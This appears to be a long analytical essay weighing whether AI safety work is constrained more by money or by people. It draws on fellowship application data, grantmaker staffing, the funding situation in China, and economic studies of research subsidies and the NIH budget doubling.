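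Donors also had not yet given away most of this money. Yearly giving was only about 1 per cent of the total and grew by about 21 per cent a year, roughly as fast as the number of people. Donors can have good reasons to wait, such as building up a staff that can choose grants well, but money they may give in ten years can't be used to hire researchers now. The third premise was therefore true of donors' wealth, but it is doubtful whether it was true of their spending. The figures cover every cause that effective altruists support, so they can't show how far money had outgrown the number of people in AI safety.

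By December 2024 Todd, who had made the original argument, was telling donors that AI safety needed their money. Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that the field had grown quickly since ChatGPT and that funding had not kept pace. More than half of the field's philanthropic money came from one source, Good Ventures, which gives on Open Philanthropy's advice. Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, and did not fund MIRI or most agent foundations research.

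Todd had just advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on a round of grants. He estimated that organisations outside Good Ventures' remit had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as those within it. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million, but gave more than $19 million and still left funding gaps. Open Philanthropy itself thought total funding was "still too low", according to *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*.

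In 2025 grants again grew faster than the number of researchers. The balance between funding and researchers can reverse twice in a few years, so it is a weak basis for career advice. Someone who retrains today will be working in five or ten years, when that balance may have changed again.

### Willing people without posts

In 2023 the founder of a new safety organisation argued that the field was wasting people it already had. From his own applicants and people rejected by other employers and training programmes, he guessed there were two to twenty suitable people for every place. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher was for people who would need up to six months and a decent mentor. Many could work for large technology companies, or already did. Without a post in AI safety, some would end up making AI more capable.

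Few of them could take up independent research, since people with families or established careers seldom want to live from one short grant to the next. He proposed that funders give teams of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a trial year, or at most $1.5 million per team. Even if more than half the teams failed, little would be lost, because most of their members would not otherwise have worked on safety.

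The founder admitted that his position biased him, and he kept the hiring figures behind his guess private. But his two thresholds explain how employers can report a shortage while good applicants report a lack of jobs. Employers in most industries expect to train new staff for months before they are useful, whereas AI safety organisations had been able to insist on people who could contribute from the first day. The rarity claimed in the first premise may therefore be partly due to employers lacking the money or senior staff to train anyone.

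He also answered those who think a few exceptional people do most of the valuable work, pointing out that the same claim would justify stopping at ten researchers, a few hundred or a million. Others want the field to search for such people as hard as top basketball teams, which check on almost anyone over seven feet tall. The American government likewise spent heavily to find and support the best physicists and mathematicians of the last century. Similar proposals range from schools devoted to alignment to an office that would turn researchers' informal results into precise mathematics. Most would need a government's budget, but the office would not.

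Low pay can also make willing people seem unavailable. A researcher who would leave a company for $400,000 a year but not for $150,000 does not appear in any nonprofit's count of candidates. In its correction, 80,000 Hours replied that raising pay is more expensive than it looks. If an organisation pays ten staff $100,000 each and offers 10 per cent more to attract an eleventh, it may have to raise everyone's pay to be fair. The new person then costs $210,000, and people who care little about money may still not join.

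This reply is hard to reconcile with the first premise. If an excellent researcher is worth millions of dollars a year, as two of the biomedical professors said, then $210,000 is a bargain. An employer that believes this and won't pay it either lacks money or is unwilling to spend it. The reply holds only if higher pay fails to attract the right people at all.

### Do researchers add up?

Both sides tend to assume that twice as many good researchers would make roughly twice as much progress. In 2023 one alignment researcher disputed this. He had noticed that whenever someone with drive and vision entered the field, that person started a new research direction instead of speeding up an existing one. He thought assistants and a few like-minded colleagues might double a leader's pace, but he had tried and failed to get several people capable of leading research to work in the same direction.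 He pointed out that if every direction took exactly 30 years to succeed, a hundred leaders, each pursuing a different direction, would take as long as one.

That result depends on each direction taking a fixed 30 years. If each direction instead had the same small chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years, the first success among n independent directions would come after 30 ÷ n years on average. Ten leaders who never cooperate would then take three years on average, the same as if they had shared the work perfectly.

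It is more realistic to assume that each direction needs some groundwork followed by a random wait. If the groundwork takes ten years and the wait averages 20, the first success takes on average 10 + 20 ÷ n years with n leaders. That is 30 years for one leader, 12 for ten and 10.2 for a hundred, so most of the time saved comes from the first few additional leaders.

Many research directions may also fail, so trying new ones raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If 20 directions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. That chance would be lower if the directions shared a mistaken assumption.

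Other replies questioned whether the pattern is permanent. Universities make researchers build on earlier work to publish, while the online forums where much alignment research appeared gave more credit for new ideas. Good researchers are also often poor managers, so a few failed attempts to coordinate them prove little. And some safety research clearly goes faster with more people. One academic reported that their group had no research engineers and that some of its projects had waited over a year because nobody could carry them out.

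A count of researchers is therefore a poor guide to progress unless it separates people who open new directions from people who speed up existing ones. This doesn't weaken the case for donating any more than the case for joining the field, since a donated salary also pays for a researcher. But it does support the argument that researchers' choices matter, because the value of an additional leader depends on whether they explore something new.

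### Research that funders like

Large grants might even slow progress if they change what researchers work on. Goodhart's law holds that something stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and funders of a young field have only rough measures of good research, such as credentials and the approval of well-known researchers. Critics argue that as funders spend more money based on these measures, applicants put more effort into scoring well on them. One researcher held back from projects such as textbooks and courses, which they thought were perhaps the most important work available, because only research results would help win the next grant or job.

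In 2016 a member of MIRI's board explained why asking researchers to explain their work clearly to funders might be especially harmful in alignment. A new idea often begins as something its author can't put into words, and then becomes an intuition shared with a few close colleagues. Later, many people find it interesting but disagree about its value, and the whole field accepts it only at the end. She thought nothing in AI safety had yet reached that final stage. Funders who ask for a clear explanation may lead researchers to explain their existing work better, which helps everyone, but may also lead them to choose only problems that will be easy to explain. Ideas that need years of confused effort would then disappear. She proposed giving researchers secure funding and letting them choose their own problems.

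One reply is that money distorts research more when it is scarce. Rejected applicants have a reason to guess what funders want and imitate it, whereas people with a guaranteed income could work on whatever they thought best. This seems right, though incomplete, and it suggests that the length and conditions of a grant matter more than its size. A five-year grant with no fixed topic distorts research less than five annual competitions for the same total sum.

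If nobody can reliably recognise good alignment research, funding more people with fewer checks may lead researchers to follow weak work rather than ignore it, as supporters of this approach expect them to. Checking applicants more thoroughly is slow and favours people who already have a reputation, which they mostly earned in existing groups. Funders can therefore support new organisations only about as fast as researchers join a group, prove themselves and leave to start another.

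### What evidence would decide the question?

The third premise is the easiest to test, provided that the test compares the money donors actually give, in a form the organisations can accept, with the number of people who meet a stated standard. The main evidence in 2021 was wealth and membership figures, which are poor substitutes for these measures.

To test the second premise, someone would have to track the people whom safety employers and fellowships turn away. If most of the capable ones were doing safety research for other employers two years later, outside institutions would be filling the gap, as Todd expected. If they had left for unrelated work, as the founder feared, more jobs would have kept them in the field.

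Only part of the first premise can be tested empirically. A funder could compare how much research applicants just above and just below its cut-off later produced. If the two groups were equally able and most of the rejected applicants had left the field, more money would have bought more research. Employers could also test whether six months of training closes the gap between rejected and successful applicants.

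Judgement is harder to test, because good judgement means choosing problems that turn out to matter. Two people who agree on how much money and how many applicants and papers the field has can still disagree about whether it needs another hundred competent researchers or one with a better idea of what to study.

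## Which is scarcer today, judging by hiring, fellowships and grants?

The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, for leaders in work on AI and other risks to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed the people coming to it, and 59 let them publish their answers. The published results list points of broad agreement, including the view that talent, not funding, is the binding constraint on AI safety. The organisers did not ask about this in the survey. They drew it from memos that attendees had written for one another, and did not report how many memos included it.

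The survey asked attendees which areas most needed significantly more resources, and let them choose up to three from a list of 14. Only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three areas at random, about 21 per cent would have chosen it. The most popular areas were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. "Resources" can mean money or people, so the answers can't show which is scarcer. They do suggest that attendees who saw a shortage of talent mostly didn't have technical researchers in mind. One respondent wanted the field to recruit experienced people who could start and lead organisations, and thought most existing fellowships served as internship schemes for AI companies.

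One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then presented their agreement as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the invitees represented about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject. One organiser agreed that the guest list leaned that way, but said that attendees' votes had largely decided which memos got attention, and that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos. Another critic named five schools of thought outside the organisers' own, including MIRI's, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

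The claim about talent also depends on who was invited. People whose grant applications failed were probably not at the meeting. Leaders of established organisations have, almost by definition, already found money, so they notice the posts they can't fill.

### Thousands of applicants

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) reviewed roughly three years of writing about hiring by people in the field, collected in late April. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Zurek had been in the field for only four months, and the acceptance rates come from her own unpublished research, but individual programmes report similar figures. A fellowship in Cape Town accepted ten people, about 1 per cent of applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative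 AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

The best data come from MATS, a nonprofit that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London. It accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the full breakdown for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
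|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The table doesn't show that 94 per cent of applicants were unsuitable, because MATS made the largest cut to shrink the pool to a size mentors could review. That cut removed 1,187 people based on scores from a language model. Another 63 people impressed a mentor enough to be ranked but were waitlisted. If MATS had accepted all of them, it would have grown by half, and its acceptance rate would still have been below 9 per cent.

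Acceptance rates also exaggerate how many people are competing, because the same people apply repeatedly. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records one applicant's experience of a single season. The applicant spent 22 hours on MATS alone, was turned down after a work test, and advised others to polish their MATS answers because most fellowships ask similar questions. If every programme accepted 3 per cent of applications, everyone applied to six programmes, and nobody received two offers, about 18 per cent of people would get a place. At those rates, 2,000 places would be filled from about 67,000 applications, submitted by about 11,000 people.

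There is also some reason to doubt the figure of 2,000 fellows. The whole field had about 1,100 people in McAleese's 2025 count, and growth of 21 to 30 per cent would add 230 to 330 a year. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If the same share of all 2,000 fellows did so, the field would gain 1,600 people in one year and more than double.

Some of the difference comes from counting the same people twice. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that 21.5 per cent of fellows had done at least one other fellowship. He also found that around 80 per cent stayed in the field. However, he covered only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and judged quickly what counted as safety work. MATS similarly warns that its own survey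 of 123 alumni attracted mostly the engaged and successful ones. Zurek suspects that fewer people stay after short or remote programmes.

McAleese probably leaves out many people, and many fellows probably never get a lasting job. To the extent that they don't, more new fellows would add little research.

### How posts stay empty

Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This can happen even when there are many applicants, because applicants are not interchangeable. If none of the 300 applicants for a research post can work without close supervision, an employer with nobody free to supervise will reject them all. A larger salary budget would not fill the post, nor would another 300 applicants like them.

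Policy jobs have other requirements that limit who can take them. Work on American policy usually means living in or near Washington, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. At least a few policy fellowships had empty places despite plenty of applications. Zurek thought this might be because too few applicants met the basic requirements.

Employers also miss good people. Zurek points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance, and that reviewers with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would do excellent work and a programme has 30 places. If half of those places go to excellent applicants, the programme turns away the other 35.

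Programmes could reduce some of this waste. Zurek suggests that they let applicants who narrowly missed a place at another programme skip the first round. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers template letters that direct rejected applicants to other openings. Better sorting like this would add researchers without requiring more applicants or much more money.

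An unfilled job is evidence of a shortage only of people who meet the employer's standard and would accept the pay offered. Raising the standard can leave a job unfilled even if the number of capable people stays the same. The evidence is stronger when there is a clear reason why a weaker candidate would not help or would do harm.

### Too few people to supervise newcomers

A lack of supervision usually limits hiring for research posts. In interviews for MATS in late 2025, 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders told John Teichman that senior people who could supervise others were scarce, even where there was money to hire. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls. Organisations therefore hired people who needed almost no guidance, and relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they trusted, because a hiring mistake would use up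 supervision they couldn't spare.

Some of them wanted to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship, because a fellow who does well under close supervision may struggle alone. Others wanted four-week trials, to test four or five times as many people. A few large organisations had room for more staff but could not get the posts approved, a limit unrelated to talent or money.

Teichman summarised impressions instead of counting anything, and MATS chose whom to interview. MATS also trains researchers with donors' money, so it benefits when people believe that trained researchers are scarce. But its main finding is awkward for a programme that trains mostly junior people, which makes the finding more believable.

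Fellowships are less clearly short of mentors. MATS accepted 27 per cent of the people who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, so willing mentors outnumbered places. It now has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. Many more researchers probably have time to advise one fellow for ten weeks than to manage an employee for years. Fellowships can therefore grow faster than the organisations their fellows hope to join. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026.

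Senior staff then limit how many fellows can find work, as in the earlier example of scarce supervisors. Suppose 1,000 people have finished fellowships and want jobs, and donors have set aside $120 million, enough to employ 600 of them at $200,000 each. If 120 senior researchers can manage staff and each can take three newcomers, there is room for only 360.

newcomers employed = min(1,000 fellows, 600 salaries, 120 × 3 supervised places) = 360

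One more person able to supervise would allow three more newcomers to start work. Another fellow would only add to the 640 people without posts, and another $1 million would only add to the $48 million unspent.

The limit can ease as newcomers become supervisors. If newcomers need supervision for two years, about 180 of the 360 finish each year. If one in six can supervise others, the field gains 30 supervisors and 90 supervised places a year. But an employer that hires only independent researchers, to save its senior staff's time, trains nobody. Every employer has a reason to do this, and the shortage will never end if they all do.

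Funding research managers can also help indirectly. Suppose one manager can take over planning, progress checks and other routine guidance for six senior researchers, each of whom can then supervise five newcomers instead of three. Twenty managers would cost $4 million a year and raise the number of supervised places to 600. The remaining $116 million would employ only 580 newcomers, so money would become the limit again.

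Nobody has measured these ratios, but the example shows why money can still help when mentors are scarce. Donors may need to pay for different staff. Zurek reports that research managers are particularly hard to find, although the job doesn't require a great researcher. Some people who plan to do research could probably achieve more by managing researchers.

### Generalists and operations staff

Many employers say that programme managers, operations staff and other generalists are harder to find than researchers. In spring 2026, two nonprofits that train newcomers reported that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while generalist openings attract hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people who meet the core requirements. The nonprofits estimated that about seven fellowships would train around 300 people for generalist jobs in 2026, and about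 20 would train 2,000 or more researchers. They were announcing a new programme for generalists at the time, so they had a reason to stress the gap, and their figures come partly from anecdotes.

Specialists in finance or law can come from outside the field, since their work differs little between employers. Zurek distinguishes them from people who run research programmes or decide whom to train, because the latter need to know what the field's organisations do and which problems they consider urgent. Employers want both that knowledge and professional experience. Most candidates have only one, because people who know the field tend to be young and experienced managers have rarely worked in it. An unfilled head of operations post can delay several research hires, so a shortage of administrators can look like a shortage of researchers.

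Zurek wrote in her review that hardly any outside groups of candidates had experience in field-building. Readers doubted that the field had looked hard enough for such people. One answered that environmental, labour and religious movements employ tens of thousands of organisers, and that the 130-year-old Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has about four million members. Zurek replied that such people exist but have no common job title or professional community through which to recruit them.

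The reader has the stronger argument. Employers that insist on hiring someone who already knows AI safety are creating part of their own shortage if an experienced organiser can learn enough about the field in six months, but not if it takes five years. Nobody seems to have tested this by hiring several experienced outsiders and following their progress. The research fellowships may be worsening the shortage, since they are the main way for newcomers to learn about the field and meet employers, but they select people for research skills and steer them towards research careers.

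Zurek is more cautious about founders and leaders. She has heard of organisations that searched a long time for a leader, but found no solid evidence that the field has too few people able to start organisations. There is clearer evidence that security specialists are scarce. Nearly half of the jobs at leading AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, and very few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety.

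### People who give away money

Before a foundation's money reaches a researcher, someone has to find and assess the project. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people do this work for AI safety worldwide. He says he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. If funders give the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, each grantmaker will be responsible for $30 million to $60 million on average, up from $9 million to $18 million in 2025.

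Hazell had read applications at Coefficient Giving, which he had just left after two and a half years. He regularly saw proposals that plausibly deserved money fail or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. Coefficient also paused an open call for proposals on AI governance, partly to free its staff for other work. This shortage of staff time explains a good deal of the disagreement about money, because a researcher with a good proposal may receive nothing even though donors have more money than they can give away.

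In May 2026 Coefficient appealed for more staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient often hired fewer people than it had planned to, and had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. A rejected applicant later posted an email in which Coefficient said it had received over 1,500 applications.

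Several readers asked why Coefficient didn't simply hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it doesn't hire people below its standard, partly because managers' time is also scarce. The readers found this hard to reconcile with tens of millions of dollars sitting unspent.

Whether they are right depends on how much value is lost by waiting. Suppose a strong grantmaker could direct $30 million well next year, and a year's delay makes the money 20 per cent less useful. Waiting would then achieve as much as spending $24 million well today, and so would hiring a runner-up now whose choices are 20 per cent worse. Coefficient should hire that runner-up if a year's delay loses more than 20 per cent, as people who expect very powerful AI within a few years usually think it does, or if the strong candidate may never appear. The case for waiting is stronger if a weak grantmaker might fund harmful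 projects or take up a good manager's time.

Another reader named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each put an extra $10 million to good use, and asked how this was possible if money was plentiful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in part-time advisers who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so giving money to promising groups did not seem to require rare skill. Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons for such gaps:

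- The organisation wants to depend less on Coefficient, and money from other donors is scarcer.
- More money would do some good, but less than Coefficient expects from its other grants.
- Coefficient funded the organisation recently and can't reassess every grantee every few months.
- The organisation is waiting for someone to consider its request.

More grantmakers would help with the last two. But an organisation that needs money from a funder other than Coefficient is short of money, however many people Coefficient hires. And if Coefficient holds money back because it expects other grants to do more good, that is reasonable only if it later finds those better projects.

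Another objection is based on the number of grantmakers relative to the size of the field. If about 1,400 people work in AI safety and 50 assess grants, there are 28 people per grantmaker, or about three ten-person organisations. That workload doesn't sound overwhelming, especially since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the comparison leaves out everyone who would join the field if someone funded them. Much of the job is spotting a missing organisation, finding a founder and helping that person start.

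The value of an extra grantmaker then depends mainly on whether this kind of recruitment works, and there is little public evidence on that. Hazell mentions a $250,000 grant to MATS in 2019, when it was a student side project; its first cohort had five fellows. He says many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. One hand-picked success can't show how often such grants fail. His account of proposals that went unfunded for lack of staff is much better evidence than his prediction that more staff would create good new organisations.

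80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money may take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that Coefficient is its main funder, so it is not an independent source. The shortage of grantmakers may ease without special effort, since Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled. But 2026 funding may be more than three times the 2025 total, so even growth like that might only keep pace.

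### What is another fellow worth?

If trained people are worth much more than they cost, money is better spent on training than on other work. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, which seems to date from about 2024, is a rare attempt to estimate what a trained researcher is worth. A blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to compare various goods with one extra technical alignment researcher from a programme like MATS. Of the 61 respondents, 50 gave usable answers. When the good was $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared their values, the median answer implied that a researcher was worth $125,000.

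The answers varied widely, and the blogger recommended that median only as a very rough starting point. Readers also couldn't tell whether "creating" a researcher meant a year's work or a whole career, which could change the value many times over.

Someone familiar with MATS's finances pointed out that even $100,000 would be four or five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. That implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000, which makes MATS look like a bargain. But the survey asked about a typical graduate, and a critic objected that the extra person admitted when a programme grows would be worse than the typical one. Most fellows had also spent dozens or hundreds of hours on existing courses and writing before they applied, and those had cost money too.

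MATS's defender replied that applicants can't be ranked on a single scale. Mentors look for different things and seldom compete for the same person, and a larger cohort sometimes makes room for a mentor whom MATS would otherwise have turned away. MATS had also often misjudged how well people would do. The defender thought the adjustment might reduce the benefit from four or five times the cost to three or four times, but no further.

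The survey's figures support the critic only if additional fellows would achieve far less than typical graduates. A fellow costs $25,000 and a typical graduate is valued at $125,000, so adding a fellow is worthwhile if that person achieves at least a fifth as much as a typical graduate. If half of such people would have entered the field anyway, the threshold rises to two-fifths. Including the cost of their earlier training would raise it further.

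The same two sides have since disagreed about whether quality has fallen. The critic thought the typical MATS fellow had become less useful with each recent cohort, and that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. MATS disputed this and said mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. The two sides may be looking at different skills, because MATS has moved from theory towards experiments, and many of its mentors mainly want people who can run experiments well.

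A more serious problem for the estimate is that a graduate is valuable only if someone can employ and supervise them. In the example with 360 supervised places and 1,000 fellows, one more fellow either gets no post or takes one from somebody else. In the second case, the field gains only the difference in ability between the two, which could be close to nothing for an ordinary fellow and very large for an exceptional one. The survey's figure of $125,000 might have been right when fellowships were smaller, but it could be far too high for the average extra fellow in 2026.

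### Where money is still short

Small independent funds do run out of money. Bergal (2023) reported that applications to the Long-Term Future Fund rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, and that its grants had become harder to get from the end of 2022. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, announced 42 grants and said that some applicants had been turned down only for lack of money. The grants cover many subjects besides AI. Funders may also blame their budgets to soften a rejection, so this explanation is more convincing when they list the projects they would have supported.

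Research fellowships also have to raise the money they spend. MATS says it couldn't run its upcoming programmes or keep essential staff without donations from Coefficient, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Tax rules make it even harder for lobbying groups to raise money, and an Anthropic employee has argued that individual donors should support these groups instead of safety research.

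In the United States and Britain, the evidence suggests that technical research is shorter of experienced people than of money, especially people who can supervise others. Employers' complaints support this because they describe the missing people in detail, unlike the Summit's general statement about talent. More applicants at the junior level would help much less. Money still limits groups that Coefficient can't or won't fund, and donors could probably relieve part of the shortage of experienced people by paying for managers and for training supervisors.

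In China, by contrast, funding seems scarcer than people who want to do the work. In a 2026 article for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, a writer who had lived in Beijing described many talented people who would have loved to work on AI safety full time. Their only options were poorly funded doctoral places and a handful of jobs, and independent work had almost no funding. The writer relied on personal contacts and counted neither the people nor the jobs, so the number of capable researchers China is losing is unknown.

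AI safety research in China is short of money even though the country has 539 billionaires with a combined $2.2 trillion. One or two of them could pay for a sizeable field. But a 2016 law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, and most large donors support established causes such as education and health. Companies provided 77 per cent of Chinese charitable donations in 2023 and individuals only 22 per cent. Total donations were about $21 billion, compared with $557 billion in the United States.

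Government-backed institutions do most of the safety work in China. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on the safety of advanced AI, but it also develops its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes began in 2025 as a network of people who already worked elsewhere, with no budget or staff of its own. Researchers at such institutions can do valuable work, but they have less freedom to spend years on an idea the state doesn't yet consider important.

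American donors can't easily fill the gap. Another 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts them under the supervision of the public security authorities. Many Chinese nonprofits that had raised 80 to 90 per cent of their money abroad came to raise that share at home in the years that followed. Even if Coefficient had all the grantmakers it wanted, it could probably employ few of the people in Beijing who are ready to start.

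## Does more money draw more researchers into a field?

If grants and salaries reliably brought capable people into AI safety, donors could fix a shortage of researchers by paying more and waiting. Nobody has tested this properly in AI safety, but economists have studied how scientists responded when governments suddenly raised research budgets in physics, engineering and biomedicine.

### More research or higher pay

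If equipment is left aside, research spending (E) is the number of researchers (N) multiplied by their average pay (w):

E = N × w

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, used this identity to show that a subsidy may not increase research at all. One company can use a grant to hire scientists away from another. But if the total number of scientists is fixed, companies as a group can only bid up their pay, and the whole subsidy goes into wages.

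The number of scientists is rarely completely fixed. Suppose a field's budget grows by 10 per cent and competition for staff raises salaries by 3 per cent. The budget then buys 1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.068 times as much research time, or about 6.8 per cent more. The split between pay and research depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which research time grows when pay rises by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is s, each extra 1 per cent of budget buys about s ÷ (s + 1) per cent more research time. A 10 per cent larger budget has these effects:

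| Elasticity of supply | Rise in pay | Rise in research time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed number of scientists) | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2.2 | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, concluded that the supply of scientists and engineers in the United States responded little to pay. He compared their wages with changes in government research spending. Between 1980 and 1984, during a military build-up, federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. A general boom in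 engineering pay is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of the effect of research subsidies may be 30 to 50 per cent too high, because they count higher wages as more research. He also found that employers without government money had to pay the higher wages too, so public spending displaced some private research.

More recent evidence is more favourable to spending. The National Interest's *Note to Trump* describes research on industries in several rich countries and on companies in France. The researchers used changes in defence budgets, which governments usually make for military reasons, not because an industry is already growing. They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 4.3 per cent more of their own money on research, and that companies hired more research staff rather than only raising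 pay. This is hard to reconcile with a strong displacement effect. Timing may explain some of the difference from earlier findings, since employers can raise pay within months but universities need years to train a scientist.

Romer blamed universities for much of the weak response. American universities awarded about as many bachelor's degrees in computer science per year at the end of the personal computer and internet booms of the 1980s and 1990s as at the start. One reason may have been that good grades were harder to get in science courses. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English. Students also knew little about the careers ahead of them. When Romer's assistant wrote to 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering, none supplied figures on its graduates' earnings.

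The supply of scientists and engineers grew when universities offered more doctoral places. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 to 19,000 a year. US citizens received about 2,000 of the additional degrees and noncitizens about 4,500. The economist Paul Romer therefore wanted governments to pay for training directly, through grants to universities and a new kind of graduate fellowship. AI safety donors have similarly paid for research fellowships.

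His worry about a fixed national supply matters less for AI safety because the field is so small. Perhaps 100,000 people were working to make machine learning more capable in 2023, and AI safety could double its technical staff by attracting fewer than 1% of them. It matters more whether money can get existing scientists to work on something else.

### The price of a new topic

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of US biomedical research, lets most applicants propose their own projects. It also runs competitions on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for each. The economist Kyle Myers used these competitions to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study.

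Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning NIH grants differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers then used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much money it takes to change what they study. If scientists whose earlier work is far from a topic apply only when the prize is large, the size of the prize shows how much they need to make the move. He estimated that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to take on a project that differed from their earlier work by 30 per cent. Changes of that size were common in his data, but $4 million is far more than a typical NIH grant. In an earlier draft, whose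 abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that even a qualitatively small change took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

Scientists' decisions to apply for funding depended much more on how close the topic was to their existing work than on how much money was on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 per cent for similarity between past work and a competition's topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

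Paying scientists to change topics can still be worthwhile. In the published version of *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that the more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He also knew of no large science funder that gave grants just to help a laboratory change its focus, without also expecting research results.

The $4 million figure probably overstates the cost in AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and staff, while a machine-learning researcher who moves into interpretability can keep using the same software and often the same models. Students cost even less to attract because they have no established topic to leave. But similarity between a researcher's current work and the new topic probably matters in AI safety too. New grants would probably attract mainly people who already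 work on related problems, such as making models robust, and draw far fewer into agent foundations, which is related to little in mainstream machine learning.

Researchers can also relabel their existing work to suit a funder. Companies do something similar when they claim tax credits for research, and American tax authorities reject 20 to 30 per cent of the spending claimed, according to Romer. A professor who adds a paragraph about AI risk to an existing project increases the number of safety papers without adding much safety research.

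### When the NIH doubled its budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised NIH spending from $14 billion to $27 billion a year, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how this affected scientists' careers.

The number of researchers grew much less. Senior life-science faculty increased by 13 per cent and postdocs in the biological sciences by 18 per cent. Postdocs have a doctorate but usually work in someone else's laboratory. The number of principal investigators, who run those laboratories, barely changed. Many of the additional postdocs were born abroad, and about half of the foreign-born postdocs had also trained abroad.

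More of the money went into larger grants than into additional ones. The average new research grant grew by 59 per cent between 1997 and 2003, from about $217,000 to $345,000, while the number of new grants grew by 30 per cent. Larger grants can pay for more staff, better equipment or higher salaries, so these figures don't show how much extra research the NIH bought. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that doubling the NIH's budget raised scientific output. The number of American biomedical publications kept growing steadily, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the extra money.

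The end of the increase hurt young scientists more than the increase had helped them. The budget stopped growing, and by 2007 inflation had cut its real value by almost 11 per cent, as measured by the biomedical price index. The NIH gave 20 per cent fewer new grants in 2006 than in 2003 while receiving 18 per cent more applications, so the success rate fell from 24 to 16 per cent. Many scientists responded to the worse odds by applying more often, which left them less time for research and for reviewing one another's proposals.

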